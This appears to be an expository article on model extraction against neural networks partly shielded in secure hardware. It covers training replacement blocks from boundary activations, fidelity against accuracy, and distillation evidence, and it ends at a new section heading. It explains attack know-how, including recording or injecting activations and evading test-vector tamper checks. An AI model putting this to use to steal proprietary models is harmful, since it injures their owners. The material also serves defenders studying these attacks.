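# Fidelity and task accuracy as success criteria for replacement network blocks

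## Shielded blocks and the replacements trained for them

A replacement block is a neural network trained to stand in for one part of a larger network. A company that ships a model to run on users' own phones and computers gives every user a copy, and a rival who extracts that copy benefits from training the company paid for. Researchers have therefore designed systems that keep some of the model's layers inside secure hardware, where the device's owner can use them but not read them. The owner may still see the data entering and leaving these layers, and with enough of it can train a replacement. How good the replacement has to be depends on its maker's goal. A replacement that does the model's job well may still differ from the original on hard cases, and even one that gives the same answers in daily use may behave quite differently on inputs nobody has tried.

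### Layers, activations and secure hardware

A neural network computes in steps, its layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020), in *DarkneTZ*, write the step, give or take the choice of letters, as

aₗ = σ(Wₗ aₗ₋₁ + cₗ)

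Here Wₗ and cₗ are the weights of layer l, which the company wants to keep secret. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every input. The function σ is non-linear, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The vector aₗ is the layer's activation, which changes with each photo or sentence the user enters.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the device, including the operating system. *ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes Arm TrustZone, the version common on phones. It runs a "Secure World" with its own private memory beside the "Normal World" of ordinary apps. An app can have the Secure World do a job, such as signing data, but cannot see inside while the job runs. Some attacks on the hardware can still extract information, for instance from traces that a computation leaves in timing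 or power use. Most work on partitioned models excludes these attacks and assumes that the TEE keeps its contents secret.

The first obstacle to putting the whole model in the TEE is memory. On the development board that Sun and colleagues used, trusted applications shared 14 MB, while AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, takes up 242 MB. The cheapest microcontrollers have tens of kilobytes of secure memory, according to *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026).

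Speed is the other obstacle, because a TEE usually can't use the graphics processor (GPU) that makes neural networks fast. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) puts the slowdown at up to about 50 times. That figure comes from *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), which compared a GPU with a network running entirely inside Intel's SGX, a TEE for desktop processors. In Zhang and colleagues' own desktop test, the slowdown ranged from about 37 times for one network to 76 for AlexNet, which fell from 495 images a second to fewer than seven.

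Nvidia's newer Hopper and Blackwell GPUs support protected computation themselves, which may make it unnecessary to split the model. But Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, report that limited availability still restricts the use of such hardware and that hiding only part of the model is still the mainstream approach.

### A model in three pieces

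Designers disagree about which part of a network to hide. Zhang and colleagues sorted ten published designs into five groups and illustrated each group on the same four-layer toy network, in which two convolutions (layers that slide small filters over an image) are each followed by a ReLU. DarkneTZ and similar designs hide the layers nearest the output. Other designs hide the layers nearest the input, the largest weights of every layer, or a random selection of layers. ShadowNet hides every ReLU and leaves the convolutions outside the shielded part, with their weights disguised.

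In the drawing for random selection, the hidden layers happen to be the first ReLU and the second convolution. These are neighbours, so the network falls into a visible beginning, a hidden middle and a visible end. That is the arrangement to keep in mind. Call the complete original network the victim model, f, and write it as

f(x) = t(b(e(x)))

where x is the input, e stands for the layers before the hidden part, b for the hidden part itself, and t for the layers after it. The shielded block b is a run of consecutive layers whose weights never leave the TEE. The weights of e and t lie in ordinary memory.

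An invented example will make this concrete. A gardening app takes a small colour photo of a leaf, 32 pixels by 32, and returns one of ten labels: nine diseases and "healthy". Its network has six layers. The first two, e, turn the 3,072 numbers of the photo into a vector h of 128 numbers. The next two, b, run in the phone's TEE and turn h into another vector z, also of 128 numbers. They hold about 33,000 weights. The last two, t, turn z into ten scores, and the app displays the label with the highest. (So small a network would fit in a phone's TEE whole; the point is only to have something easy to picture.)

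Since e runs on the ordinary processor, h must pass from there into the TEE. In DarkneTZ, as Mo and colleagues describe it, the ordinary side writes the activation of its last layer to a buffer in shared memory, and the trusted side reads it. In the leaf app, the TEE then sends z back to the ordinary processor, because t needs it. Anyone who controls the phone's operating system can read both vectors in transit. These vectors are the boundary activations, and each photo yields one pair, h and z = b(h).

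Other ways of splitting the network expose less. In DarkneTZ the shielded layers come last, so there is no t, and they return the prediction. TBNet, one of the systems that *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reviews, also lets only the final result out of the TEE. When the shielded layers come first, their input is the raw photo.

Some designs go further and mask the activations. In Tramèr and Boneh's version, the TEE adds a secret random vector m to an activation h and sends h + m to the GPU. The GPU multiplies by the weights and returns W(h + m), which equals Wh + Wm. The TEE then subtracts Wm, which it computed beforehand, to get Wh. The GPU handles only values that look random. Tramèr and Boneh wanted to keep a user's data private from a server. ShadowNet uses masks to protect the model, and leaves only the network's input and final output unmasked, because the adversary knows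 those anyway. *Amulet* (2025) masks the raw input as well, because a user who can choose it might build inputs that reveal something about the weights.

Masking works only if the outside computation is linear. Nobody can subtract the mask from the result of a ReLU applied to h + m, so masked designs keep the non-linear steps in the TEE and move data in and out at every layer. In the leaf app, masking h alone would not be enough, because the owner holds e and can compute h from the photo. The mask would have to cover z, and then t could no longer run outside the TEE in its present form.

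Saini and colleagues report that Soter disguises the weights it sends to the GPU by multiplying them by a secret number, but sends the activations in plain form. Several systems save time by building all their masks from the same small set of components, and Saini and colleagues used that regularity to recover the secrets the masks were protecting. When masking works, an observer has nothing useful to train a replacement block on. Replacement blocks threaten designs like the leaf app's, in which h and z cross the boundary in readable form.

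### Training the replacement

Suppose the phone's owner photographs 5,000 leaves over a summer and keeps the boundary activations. The record is a list of 5,000 questions put to the shielded block, h₁, h₂ and so on, each with the block's reply. The owner takes a new network r, which accepts 128 numbers and returns 128, and adjusts its weights until its replies come close to the recorded ones. In symbols, training looks for the r that minimises

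(1/n) Σᵢ ‖r(hᵢ) − b(hᵢ)‖²

with n the number of recorded pairs. The double bars with the square mean: subtract the two vectors entry by entry, square the differences and add them up. The quantity is an activation error, the average squared difference between what the replacement block and the shielded block put out. Nobody needs b's weights to compute it, since the recorded z already supplies b(h). With r in place of b the owner has a complete working copy, the surrogate model t(r(e(x))).

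This is ordinary regression, and engineers routinely use it on models they own. *Puzzle* (2024) builds more efficient versions of large language models this way, training each new block alone on the activations of the block it will replace. Its loss divides the new block's squared error by that of a block that always outputs zeros, so 1 means the new block does no better than outputting zeros and 0 means it matches the training data perfectly. *NanoSD* (2026) trains 30 substitute blocks for an image generator in the same way. *Attention Editing* (2026) applies the method to the attention layers of language models, splitting one hard training problem into many small, well-behaved ones.

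After matching blocks locally, *Attention Editing* adds a second stage that trains the whole model end to end. It replaces many blocks at once, so in the finished model each new block receives the slightly wrong output of the one before. But the leaf app has a single hidden block, and its replacement receives exactly the h that b would have received, because the owner's copy of e is the original.

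The formula contains no correct labels, so if the victim model mistakes mildew for rust, training still pulls r towards the recorded z that led to the mistake. The sum runs only over the recorded activations, so the formula doesn't directly constrain r at any other h.

### Watching, choosing and injecting

Which activations are recorded depends on what the observer can do. In passive collection, the observer records activations from ordinary use and doesn't choose inputs to probe the block. For the leaf app, these activations come from roughly the mix of leaf photos that gardeners take. This mix is the deployment distribution, and inputs drawn from it are natural inputs.

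An observer who chooses raw inputs can give the app off-distribution inputs, which are rare or absent in normal use, such as street signs, random noise or a photo altered by a few pixels. These widen the record, but they all still pass through e, so the block only receives vectors that e can produce. Someone who can inject activations, however, bypasses e and can give the block any 128 numbers, including combinations that no photo could produce.

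Researchers studying these attacks assume different combinations of the three. Mo and colleagues allow the adversary to be the device's own user, a malicious app or a compromised operating system. The difference matters because a malicious app that passively spies on someone else's phone gets only what that person photographs, whereas the phone's owner can photograph anything. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI that runs on phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) judge that observing or interfering with a model's execution is practical on a device the attacker owns and has instrumented, but requires much stronger assumptions on another user's phone.

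Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, assume an "honest-but-curious" owner, who lets the software run as designed and records every vector that crosses the boundary. "Honest" means that the owner does not tamper with the protocol, but the owner may still choose inputs and query the model to collect labelled examples, typically numbering less than 1% of the original training set.

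Saini and colleagues also let their adversary intercept and modify the traffic, which injection requires. Soter and a similar system, TSQP, try to detect such tampering by mixing test vectors with known answers into the real data and ending the session if the GPU returns a wrong result. Saini and colleagues found a way to distinguish the test vectors from the real data and so evade the check. A design without such a check has even less protection against an owner who wants to inject.

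So a device owner may well have all three kinds of access. Passive collection is still the case to study first, because it requires the least from the attacker, it looks like normal use from inside the TEE, and any protection that fails against it will also fail against the other two.

### The fully shielded baseline

Even if the whole model were hidden, the owner could still copy it by photographing leaves, noting the label the app gives each one and training their own network on the results. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls access to only inputs and outputs black-box access, and calls it grey-box access when the attacker also has partial inside information. A partitioned model gives the owner grey-box access.

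The fully shielded baseline is the attacker's result when the entire model sits in the TEE and only its final answers are visible. Zhang and colleagues measure partitioned designs against this baseline. Their attacker receives labels without confidence scores, as in all 24 popular Android apps they checked. The attacker may start from a suitable public pre-trained model and may query the victim on fewer inputs than 1% of its training set.

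The baseline can be very low under those terms. For ResNet18, a standard image classifier, the copy got about 20% right on the ten-class CIFAR-10 pictures. Guessing would get 10%, and a copy of the unprotected model got 96%. An attacker with more queries would do better, so the baseline depends on the amount of data available to the attacker as well as on the model.

For the leaf app, a fair comparison gives both attackers the same 5,000 photos. If the whole network is hidden, the owner gets 5,000 labels, each one of ten possible choices. If only b is hidden, the owner has the exact weights of four of the six layers and 5,000 pairs of vectors, with 128 numbers in each vector. The protection lost by hiding only b is whatever the second owner can do that the first cannot.

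## Task accuracy and fidelity on the inputs met in use

Suppose the phone's owner has trained a replacement block for the leaf app and tests the resulting surrogate on 1,000 new photos. The surrogate's task accuracy is the share of its labels that match the diseases a plant pathologist found on the same leaves. Its fidelity is the share that match the original app's labels. The pathologist's and the app's labels differ wherever the app is wrong, so no surrogate can match both on those photos.

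### Definitions and motives

The formal definitions come from Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. A classifier's output is a vector of probabilities, one per label, and its answer is the label with the highest probability. For a victim f and a surrogate g, the definitions are, in slightly simplified notation:

task accuracy = Pr[ top label of g(x) = y ], with (x, y) drawn from D_A

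fidelity = Pr[ S(g(x), f(x)) = 1 ], with x drawn from D_F

D_A is the distribution of the task, which pairs each input x with its correct answer y. D_F is a distribution of inputs alone, because fidelity doesn't use correct answers. The similarity function S is 1 if the two outputs count as the same and 0 if they don't. Jagielski and colleagues use label agreement, where S is 1 when the two top labels are equal. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two measures by what the copy is compared with, which is the ground truth for task accuracy and the victim model for fidelity. Functional equivalence, which requires the same output as the victim on every possible input, is stricter than either.

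An attacker may want a copy for two reasons, which Jagielski and colleagues call theft and reconnaissance. The motive for theft is economic, since the attacker wants a valuable model without paying for the data, expertise and computation behind it. Task accuracy is the natural measure for theft, because a rival seller of gardening apps would benefit from a surrogate that is correct where the original is wrong.

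In reconnaissance, the attacker uses the copy to prepare a later attack on the original. The attacker can read all of the copy's weights and use them to search for adversarial examples, inputs changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. They can also use the copy for membership inference, working out whether a particular record was in the original's training data. For example, a plant nursery that wants the app to label its diseased stock "healthy" needs a copy that gets the same inputs wrong as the app, and a more accurate copy may be less useful to it.

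### What a fidelity figure has to state

The abstract of Jagielski and colleagues' paper describes fidelity more loosely, as matching the victim's predictions "on any input", which, read literally, means functional equivalence. Under the formal definition, fidelity is defined only for a particular D_F and S, and changing either can change the result greatly.

The surrogate's fidelity depends on the input distribution. For example, it might give the app's label on 95% of photos taken in gardens and 70% of photos taken under greenhouse lamps. For someone copying the product, the deployment distribution is the obvious choice. Jagielski and colleagues note that an attacker building adversarial examples would instead care about a perturbed distribution, and that membership inference requires the natural distribution, including its outliers. They add that such distributions tend to occupy a small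 part of the space of possible inputs, which makes fidelity much easier to achieve than functional equivalence.

Even when the input distribution is stated, the figure is an average over it. If 80% of the photos show healthy leaves, a surrogate that matches the app on all of those and on only half of the diseased ones still has 90% fidelity. Two surrogates with the same score may also miss different photos. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, extracted classifiers trained on US census data and made 5,000 variants of each surrogate by randomly switching off a small share of its units. On the task of predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, they found a variant that contradicted the reference surrogate on 8% to 10% of people, even when they switched off at most 3% of the units to keep fidelity high. That is the worst case among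 thousands of variants, so a typical pair would differ less. But the average still doesn't show how well a surrogate matches the original on particular inputs, such as those the nursery cares about.

The choice of S matters most when a model is unsure. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give two examples with two possible labels. In the first, one model outputs probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and another outputs 0.51 and 0.49. Label agreement counts these outputs as different, although they are almost identical. In the second, one model outputs 0.99 and 0.01 while the other outputs 0.51 and 0.49. These count as the same, even though the first model is nearly certain and the other is close to guessing.

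The usual way to compare whole probability vectors is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ)

where p is the victim's vector and q the surrogate's. It is zero when they are equal and grows as they part. With natural logarithms it comes to 0.0008 for the pair that disagrees on the label and 0.62 for the pair that agrees. Users of the leaf app see only a label, so label agreement captures what they would notice. Membership inference works better when the copy reproduces the victim's confidence closely, and there the KL divergence is more informative. From here on, "fidelity" without qualification means label agreement.

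Models that write text need a different measure of fidelity, because two good answers rarely match word for word. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, used six methods to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 queries to a 70-billion-parameter one. They measured fidelity with BERTScore, which rates the similarity of two texts by comparing a language model's internal representations of their words. Two of the methods, SeqKD and Model Leeching, had nearly equal average accuracy over six tasks (61.10% and 61.05%), but their fidelity scores were 0.337 and 0.073. SeqKD trains on the larger model's complete replies, whereas Model Leeching keeps only the answers it extracts from them, so much of the gap in fidelity may reflect differences in wording rather than content.

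A victim may also give different answers to the same input. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) studies such a network and uses 25 queries per input to estimate how often it gives its most common answer. On average, no surrogate can match a single answer from the victim more often than that. The leaf app always gives the same label for the same photo, so a surrogate could match it up to 100% of the time.

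### How far fidelity constrains accuracy

Suppose both measures come from the same inputs. Where the surrogate and the victim give the same label, they are both right or both wrong, so those inputs add equally to the two accuracies. Any gap between the accuracies has to come from inputs on which the models disagree. With fidelity F, these are a share 1 − F of the total, and the gap is widest if one model is right on all of them. Hence

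|A_victim − A_surrogate| ≤ 1 − F

where A stands for task accuracy. If the app is right on 90% of photos and the surrogate has 97% fidelity, the surrogate must be right on between 87% and 93%. The owner can use this without a pathologist. Fidelity needs no correct labels, so 97% agreement on new photos is enough to show that the surrogate is at most three points less accurate than the app on photos of that kind, however accurate the app may be.

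Accuracy puts a much looser limit on fidelity. Suppose two models each label 900 of 1,000 photos correctly. If they give the same wrong labels to the same 100 photos, they agree on all 1,000. If they get the same 100 photos wrong but always choose different wrong labels, they agree on 900. If their mistakes fall on separate photos, they agree on only 800, because each model is right where the other is wrong. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, gives general limits on the rate of disagreement, which is at least the difference between the two error rates and at most their sum (or 100%, if the sum is larger).

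### Agreement without copying

If two models are each right on 90% of 1,000 photos and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the photos. Both are wrong on 1%, and if wrong answers are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, the models give the same wrong label on a ninth of those photos. They therefore agree on about 81.1% of the photos, or 811, within the possible range of 800 to 1,000. Two independent models that are each right half the time would both be right on only 25%.

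So 81% fidelity between two models of 90% accuracy is no evidence that one has imitated the other. Goel and colleagues correct for this by asking how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the models achieve:

(F − F_chance) / (1 − F_chance)

A fidelity of 93% then becomes (0.93 − 0.811) / (1 − 0.811), or about 0.63. This score depends on how F_chance is calculated. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for agreement between human raters, derives it from how often each label occurs. With ten equally common labels, F_chance would be 10%, which any decent classifier beats easily.

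A chance-corrected score still depends partly on accuracy. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used a similar chance-corrected score, called error consistency, to compare the mistakes of image classifiers and people. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that this score cannot be high for two classifiers whose accuracies differ a lot. A low score for a weak surrogate may therefore reflect little more than its low accuracy.

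Assuming that models err independently also sets the baseline for fidelity too low, since some photos are hard for every model. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) examines pairs of networks with the same architecture, trained separately until they make no errors on their training data. On new inputs, the rate at which they disagree nearly equals their error rate. Two such networks with 90% accuracy would agree on about 90% of inputs without either having seen the other's answers. A surrogate with 93% fidelity is 3 percentage points above that baseline, out of a possible 10.

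Language models show the same pattern, sometimes strongly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the benchmark questions that both got wrong, although no direct relationship between the two models is publicly known.

In knowledge distillation, a network called the student learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. To measure baseline agreement rather than guess it, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, train a second student in the same way from a different teacher, then check how often it agrees with the original teacher. Only the first student's additional agreement counts as imitation of that particular teacher, and in their experiments it was often small. For a partitioned model, the fully shielded baseline similarly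 measures how much fidelity an attacker gets without any boundary activations.

### Where the two goals conflict

Suppose that the app mislabels 100 of 1,000 photos, and that in 40 of those it calls mildew rust. A surrogate that repeats every mistake has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy, while one that labels every photo correctly has 90% fidelity and 100% accuracy. Each mistake that a surrogate corrects lowers its fidelity by 0.1 percentage points.

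For a surrogate that is worse than the victim, though, the goals mostly pull in the same direction. Take one that is right on 800 photos where the app is right on 900, and say they disagree on 160. On 120 of those only the app is right, on 20 only the surrogate is, and on the other 20 both are wrong in different ways. If the surrogate adopted the app's answer on all 160, it would gain 120 correct answers and lose 20, and so reach 900. In general,

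A_victim − A_surrogate = Pr(only the victim is right) − Pr(only the surrogate is right)

so switching to the victim's answer on a randomly chosen disagreement helps, on average, exactly when the victim is the more accurate model. Real training doesn't pick disagreements at random, and the result depends on which ones it removes.

*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) tests distillation on networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 pairs tested, cutting the KL divergence by more than half on average. It also removed many more mistakes than it added. But on jets where a student trained alone did better than the teacher, distillation moved the student's predictions towards the teacher's mistakes.

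### The extractions of 2019

Jagielski and colleagues reported both accuracy and fidelity for several attacks. Two of the victim models classified small colour pictures. One recognised house numbers from the SVHN dataset with 97.36% accuracy, and the other recognised the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10 with 95.75% accuracy. The attacker had the victim's training pictures without their labels and used the victim to label between 250 and 4,000 of them. One kind of surrogate was trained only on the labelled pictures. The other was trained with MixMatch, a method that also uses the unlabelled ones. Each cell gives accuracy and then fidelity, in per cent.

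| Dataset and method | 250 labels | 1,000 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, labelled pictures only | 79.25 / 79.48 | 89.47 / 89.87 | 94.25 / 94.71 |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 95.82 / 96.38 | 96.87 / 97.45 | 97.07 / 97.61 |
| CIFAR-10, labelled pictures only | 53.35 / 53.61 | 73.47 / 73.96 | 86.51 / 87.37 |
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 87.98 / 88.79 | 90.63 / 91.39 | 93.29 / 93.99 |

Fidelity and surrogate accuracy rise together and always differ by less than one percentage point, but this does not mean that the surrogates copied all of the victims' mistakes. Fidelity minus the surrogate's accuracy equals the share of inputs on which both models make the same mistake, minus the share on which only the surrogate is right. For the best CIFAR-10 surrogate, this difference is 0.70 points. The victim is wrong on 4.25% of the pictures, so the two models make the same mistake on between 0.70%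 and about 2.5% of them. This surrogate, with 94% fidelity, therefore reproduced at most about 58% of the victim's mistakes, and possibly only about a sixth.

The largest experiment used a victim that Facebook had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. It was then among the best classifiers for ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 labels. The scores are top-5, meaning they are based on a model's five most probable labels instead of one. The larger of two surrogates reached 94.26% accuracy and 96.24% fidelity when trained on the victim's outputs for all 1.3 million public training pictures. The same network trained on the public labels instead reached 93.70% and 95.11%. With a tenth of the pictures, it reached 84.81% and 86.36% using the victim's outputs, and 83.50% and 84.96% using the public labels. The victim's outputs improved both scores each time, but fidelity was nearly as high without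 them because two networks that are good at ImageNet agree on most pictures.

### Students that fail to match their teachers

Stanton and colleagues tested on several tasks whether a student with the same architecture as its teacher learns to give the same answers, given enough examples. Such a student could match its teacher perfectly, because it could have the same weights. They trained the students only on the teachers' outputs so that correct labels could not interfere.

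On an easy task, the student network closely matched its teacher. The teacher was LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, trained on only 200 examples, so it made many mistakes for the student to copy. When the student was trained on the teacher's outputs for the full set of 60,000 digits and several hundred thousand other handwritten characters, the two agreed on over 99% of test digits.

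Stanton and colleagues tested ResNet-56, a deeper network, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object. Adding up to 50,000 artificial pictures to the training set raised the student's agreement with its teacher on test pictures, but agreement stayed below 80%. The student was more accurate than its teacher when the training set was small, and its accuracy fell as its fidelity grew.

A student network might fail to match its teacher on new pictures for two reasons. The training examples might be too few or of the wrong kind to pin down the teacher's behaviour on those pictures, or training might fail to find the solution even where the examples specify it. More varied examples helped only a little, and the evidence for the second explanation was stronger. A student trained on the 50,000 artificial pictures disagreed with its teacher on about 5% of those same pictures. With heavily altered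 pictures (rotated, flipped and recoloured), the disagreement reached 40%.

In experiments with a smaller network, ResNet-20, the student matched its teacher on 79% of the training pictures after the usual 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000 passes. Stanton and colleagues then started students from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the blend, training settled on a poor solution, but at 37.5% the student came to agree with the teacher almost completely. A good solution therefore existed, but training from a random start did not reach it.

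These students had to learn an entire network from its final probabilities. The leaf app's replacement block only has to imitate two layers, and it has 128 target numbers for every photo, so its fidelity should be higher for the same effort. But a network that can represent the right solution won't necessarily learn it, so an attacker (or a defender estimating what an attacker could do) has to measure the fidelity of the trained surrogate.

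### When closer imitation raises accuracy

Stanton and colleagues repeated the ResNet-56 experiment with a better teacher, an ensemble of three networks whose probabilities they averaged. As they added artificial pictures, the student's fidelity rose as before, but its accuracy also rose slightly. The teacher was much more accurate than the student, so when the two disagreed, the teacher's answer was usually the better one.

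Their results on ImageNet and on IMDB, a set of film reviews to sort into positive and negative, follow the same pattern:

| Task and teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, one network | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| IMDB, five networks | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet, one network | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet, five networks | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

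A student trained on a single teacher of the same kind was more accurate than the teacher, which was only possible because the two disagreed on some inputs. A student trained on an ensemble of five teachers had higher fidelity and accuracy than the first student, but was less accurate than the ensemble. The table alone can't show that the higher fidelity caused the higher accuracy, because the teacher was also better. The experiment with three networks is better evidence because the teacher stayed the same.

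The gap between teacher and student is widest when the student has little data, as an attacker usually does. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, trained a teacher on all of CIFAR-100 and gave students of the same architecture varying amounts of the data. With a tenth of the data, a student trained on correct labels reached 35.4% accuracy, while one trained on the teacher's outputs reached 60.8%. With all of it, the two students reached 74.4% and 76.5%. An attacker with few recordings can therefore gain much accuracy by imitating the teacher, even if the only goal is theft.

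The link between fidelity and performance looks weak among language models. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled students from the Qwen and Llama families, using three methods and 19 tasks in mathematics, common sense and instruction following. In mathematics, distillation improved the smallest Qwen model, which has half a billion parameters, by about 10%, but the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gained almost nothing.

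For the 14 tasks with definite answers, Ramesh and colleagues ranked the students by performance and by agreement with the teacher, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. It can run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The values lay between −0.63 and 0.21, and only two were statistically significant, both negative and both for sets of arithmetic problems. They also compared the wording of the students' and teachers' written reasoning, on 11 tasks, and found no significant correlation with performance at all. (It isn't entirely clear what "performance" means in these rankings. The paper's discussion of similar correlations treats it as the improvement from distillation, not the final score.)

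*Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) reports a similar result for images. In four pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, agreement between student and teacher was about the same in every pair, but only some of the students gained accuracy from distillation.

These results are consistent with the bound. On MultiArith, one of the two arithmetic sets with a negative correlation, Ramesh and colleagues report agreement as high as 94.5% between a small student and the 14-billion-parameter teacher. Two models that agree this often can differ in accuracy on those problems by at most 5.5 points. Within that margin, the student that agrees more often with the teacher may well be less accurate. High fidelity to a good victim therefore guarantees good performance, but ranking surrogates by fidelity does not necessarily rank them by accuracy. Performance also depends on the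 quality of the victim. When Ramesh and colleagues used teachers not trained for the task, the students' performance dropped by as much as 40%.

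## What it means to match a block everywhere

A surrogate with 99% fidelity on garden photos may still differ from the app on other photos. An attacker who wants a copy that never differs could look for the app's own weights or any weights that compute the same function. Inputs and outputs alone are not enough to identify a ReLU network's weights, but they are sometimes enough to reproduce its function.

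### Different weights, same function

Jagielski and colleagues define exact extraction as copying the victim model's architecture and all its weights. They call this goal a strawman because many sets of weights give a ReLU network the same behaviour, and no query can show which set the victim has.

One neuron is enough to see why. Say it has two inputs, with weights 2 and −1, a bias of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3. For the inputs 4 and 5 it computes 8 − 5 + 1 = 4, ReLU leaves the 4 unchanged, and the next layer receives 3 × 4 = 12. Now multiply the incoming weights and the bias by 10, and divide the outgoing weight by 10. The neuron computes 40, and the next layer receives 0.3 × 40 = 12 again. For the inputs 1 and 5 the sum is −2 before the change and −20 after it, and ReLU turns both into zero. In general, for any c greater than zero,

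(v/c) · ReLU(c(w·h + β)) = v · ReLU(w·h + β)

where w stands for the incoming weights, β for the bias and v for the outgoing weights. The next layer's own biases stay as they are. A negative c would not work, because ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that rescaling also fails for activation functions such as tanh, whereas reordering the neurons within a layer works with any of them.

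The leaf app's block has one layer of 128 neurons between h and z, and the outputs of these neurons never leave the TEE. Each neuron can have its own c, and the neurons can be arranged in about 4 × 10²¹⁵ orders. But the 128 numbers in z must be in a fixed order and on a fixed scale for t to use them correctly.

Two networks with the same function need not even have the same number of layers. For example,

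ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

Both sides equal 0 when x is negative, x when x is between 0 and 1, and 1 when x is greater than 1. The left side is a network with one hidden layer of two neurons, and the right side has two hidden layers of one neuron each. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) uses a pair of networks with different depths to prove that symmetries within single layers, such as rescaling and reordering, don't account for every case of equal behaviour. However, the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reports that when no layer is wider than the one before it, rescaling and reordering are the only symmetries for some fraction of all possible weight settings, though that fraction may be small.

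A company can't show that its block is safe by pointing out that a replacement has different weights, because the replacement may still compute exactly the same function.

### Three domains for a block in the middle

Functional equivalence means giving the same output as the original on every input in a stated domain. Since computers round their results, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, allow for small errors. They call two models f and g (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set S if

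Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ, with x drawn from S

With δ = 0, the outputs differ by at most ε everywhere in S. With a larger δ, the models may differ by any amount on a fraction δ of the inputs, and the definition becomes a kind of fidelity that compares numbers instead of labels.

For a whole model, S is a set of raw inputs. For the leaf app's block, S is a set of vectors h, and three choices are reasonable, each contained in the next. The smallest contains the natural activations, which e produces from natural inputs. The next contains the reachable activations, which e could produce from any valid photo, whether it shows a leaf, a street sign or random noise. The largest contains all vectors of 128 numbers.

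These sets differ enormously in size. A photo has 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, and almost all of the 256³⁰⁷² possible photos look like coloured noise, so natural inputs are a tiny part of what e could receive. The reachable activations are also a small part of all vectors. If e ends in a ReLU, no entry of h can be negative, which rules out all but one of the 2¹²⁸ combinations of plus and minus signs. Language models usually have a different restriction: they rescale the vector that enters their last layer to a fixed length, so it lies on a sphere (*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, 2026).

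A replacement block only has to match the original on the reachable activations for the surrogate to be functionally equivalent to the app. Both models compute h = e(x) with the same e, so if r(h) = b(h), t receives the same vector in both and returns the same ten scores. For example, a replacement could add 1,000 × ReLU(−h₁) to every entry of b(h), where h₁ is the first entry of h. Its output would be badly wrong whenever h₁ is negative, but if e ends in a ReLU, no photo produces a negative h₁.

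Someone who injects activations could reveal the error. It could also appear if the owner retrained e for a new camera or moved the replacement block into another network, since either change would alter which activations can reach the block. An attacker who leaves e unchanged and feeds photos to the surrogate gains nothing by matching b on all vectors rather than only the reachable ones.

The same reasoning applies to single weights. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) count a weight as effective on a set of inputs only if some input in the set switches on both of the neurons it connects. They examined two networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, over the region where each input value lies between −1,000 and 1,000. Even over this large region, about 100 weights in each network had no effect, more than the 64 that connect one hidden layer to the next.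 A copy doesn't have to reproduce the values of these weights, as long as its own values never switch on a neuron that the original leaves off.

Which inputs count as valid is a choice. The leaf app's owner runs e in ordinary memory and could give it a pixel value of −900, which no camera produces. Results for inputs like that may therefore be weak evidence about results for photos, and the reverse is also true.

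### What can happen in the worst case

Jagielski and colleagues proved two results about how hard functional equivalence can be.

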